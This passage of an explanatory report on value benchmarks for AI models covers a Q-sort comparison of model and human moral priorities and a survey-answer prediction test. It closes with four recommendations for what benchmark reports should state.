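Most of these methods allow a model to endorse everything. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a Q-sort, which forces a choice. They asked 35 people from 22 countries to sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority. Each column held a fixed number of statements, with only eight in the highest. Twelve models each ranked the same statements 20 times, and the researchers divided each ranking into columns of the same sizes.

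Zheng and colleagues found three viewpoints in how people ordered the statements. Twenty-two people clearly represented the viewpoint they called empathic protection, eight represented civic decency, and five represented liberty and accountability. The researchers didn't have to decide the number of viewpoints in advance. But the method still relied on theory, because they had chosen the statements to cover Schwartz's 19 values and given each statement one of those values as its main label.

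The models' maps of the statements resembled the human map only weakly. One measure of similarity, on which 1 is a perfect match, never exceeded 0.37, and the other never exceeded 0.18. Two Qwen3 models had no score because they gave the same ranking every time and the method needs variation between runs.

That requirement points to a serious problem with the comparison. The human map shows how three viewpoints differ, while each model's map shows how its rankings vary when it repeats the task. There is little reason to expect random variation in one model to resemble disagreement among people. Comparing a model's average ranking with the closest of the three human viewpoints is fairer, but the typical correlation was still only 0.14, and the highest was 0.33.

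Unstable rankings could explain much of this mismatch too. When the researchers reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under the two wordings correlated at only 0.10 at one setting and 0.30 at another. By a standard result in test theory, a measure's correlation with anything else can't be expected to exceed the square root of its correlation with an equivalent version of itself. The ceilings for GPT-5.1 are therefore about 0.31 and 0.55, even if its underlying priorities were identical to a person's.

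The task was also harder for the models in one respect, because they had to produce a complete ranking of 140 statements, while people moved statements into columns on a screen. Asking models to compare a few statements at a time would show whether their priorities are unstable or whether they just rank long lists poorly. Zheng and colleagues still show why consistency under repetition is a poor test of validity, since the Qwen3 models were perfectly consistent but provided no evidence of a human-like structure.

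### Predicting one person's answers

A benchmark can also do without categories. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, models predicted some of a World Values Survey respondent's statements from others. The table shows how often several methods were right when the researchers simplified the statements into broad positions.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45% |
| GPT-4o, with no information about the person | 55% |
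| GPT-4o, with demographic details only | 60% |
| GPT-4o, with 50 of the person's statements | 61% |
| GPT-4o, with 200 of the person's statements | 63% |
| Most common answer among all respondents | 65% |
| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 74% |
| Small model trained on the survey | 74% |

Even when given 200 of a person's statements, GPT-4o did slightly worse than always guessing the most popular answer. Jiang and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on other respondents' answers. It did far better than GPT-4o, but no better than finding the respondents who had agreed with the person most often and taking their most common answer. This suggests that GPT-4o mainly lacked information about which answers tend to occur together, which a simple statistical method can supply without a theory of values.

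Some answers were much harder to predict than others. On the questions behind Inglehart's postmaterialism measure, the ten models that Jiang and colleagues tested were right only 30% to 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Models with the same overall accuracy can also differ in how evenly they perform across demographic groups. Llama 3.1 70B and one version of GPT-4o were both right 63.7% of the time, but GPT-4o's accuracy varied about one and a half times as much between groups.

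A test that avoids categories still depends on some choices about what a value is. The survey's designers chose the questions, some of which are about happiness or how common corruption is. A person who thinks officials are corrupt may value honesty just as much as one who thinks they aren't. The test also can't detect a value that the survey doesn't cover. A model that correctly predicts that someone feels bound by a promise to a parent might still advise them to break it.

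This is still a useful skill to test in a chatbot that gives personal advice. A model that could infer from someone's earlier remarks how much they care about family duty would be less likely to assume they hold the average view. But the test should accompany a measure of what the model recommends, because a model can infer someone's values correctly and still give advice that disregards them.

### What the report of a benchmark should state

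All of these designs make assumptions about values, so designers should publish those assumptions with the scores. Four statements would cover the most important ones. An imaginary benchmark that uses Schwartz's ten values to score chatbots' advice about family and work can serve as an example.

1. **Its concept of value.** The report could state: "We measure which goals a chatbot's advice favours. We don't measure its stated values or whether its advice is good." A reader would then know that a high score for achievement is not a mark of quality.

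2. **Its theory and how the benchmark uses it.** The designers should name the version of the theory, because ten values and 19 give different averages. They should state which parts of the theory they kept, who or what assigned replies to its categories, and whether the scores showed the structure it predicts. If they publish a total, they should give the weights and the reason for them.

3. **Its known omissions.** For this benchmark, the list would include patience, and filial piety as distinct from obedience. The designers should also describe how they looked for omissions, for example by asking people from several cultures to read a sample of replies and name any value that the categories missed. "We found no omissions" means little if nobody looked.

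4. **Its results under a second theory.** The designers should score the same replies again and report how many of their conclusions change.

The fourth statement takes the most work, but designers can reuse the replies already collected. The second theory should differ from the first in ways that matter for the benchmark's purpose. Gouveia's six values would be a weak check on Schwartz's ten because the two lists overlap heavily. Curry's theory would be a better choice for a benchmark on advice about ageing parents, since it has a separate category for duty to family.

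The designers could ask which of two chatbots gives advice closer to that of a particular group of people, as in the example of models P and Q. With 33 chatbots, there are 528 pairs. If switching to the second theory reverses the result for 53 pairs, the designers can report that about 10% of the comparisons depend on the choice of theory, and list them. Reversals between chatbots that were almost tied would matter little. If the chatbot that came first under Schwartz's theory came 20th under Curry's, someone choosing a chatbot for a carers' helpline would need to know that before relying on either ranking.
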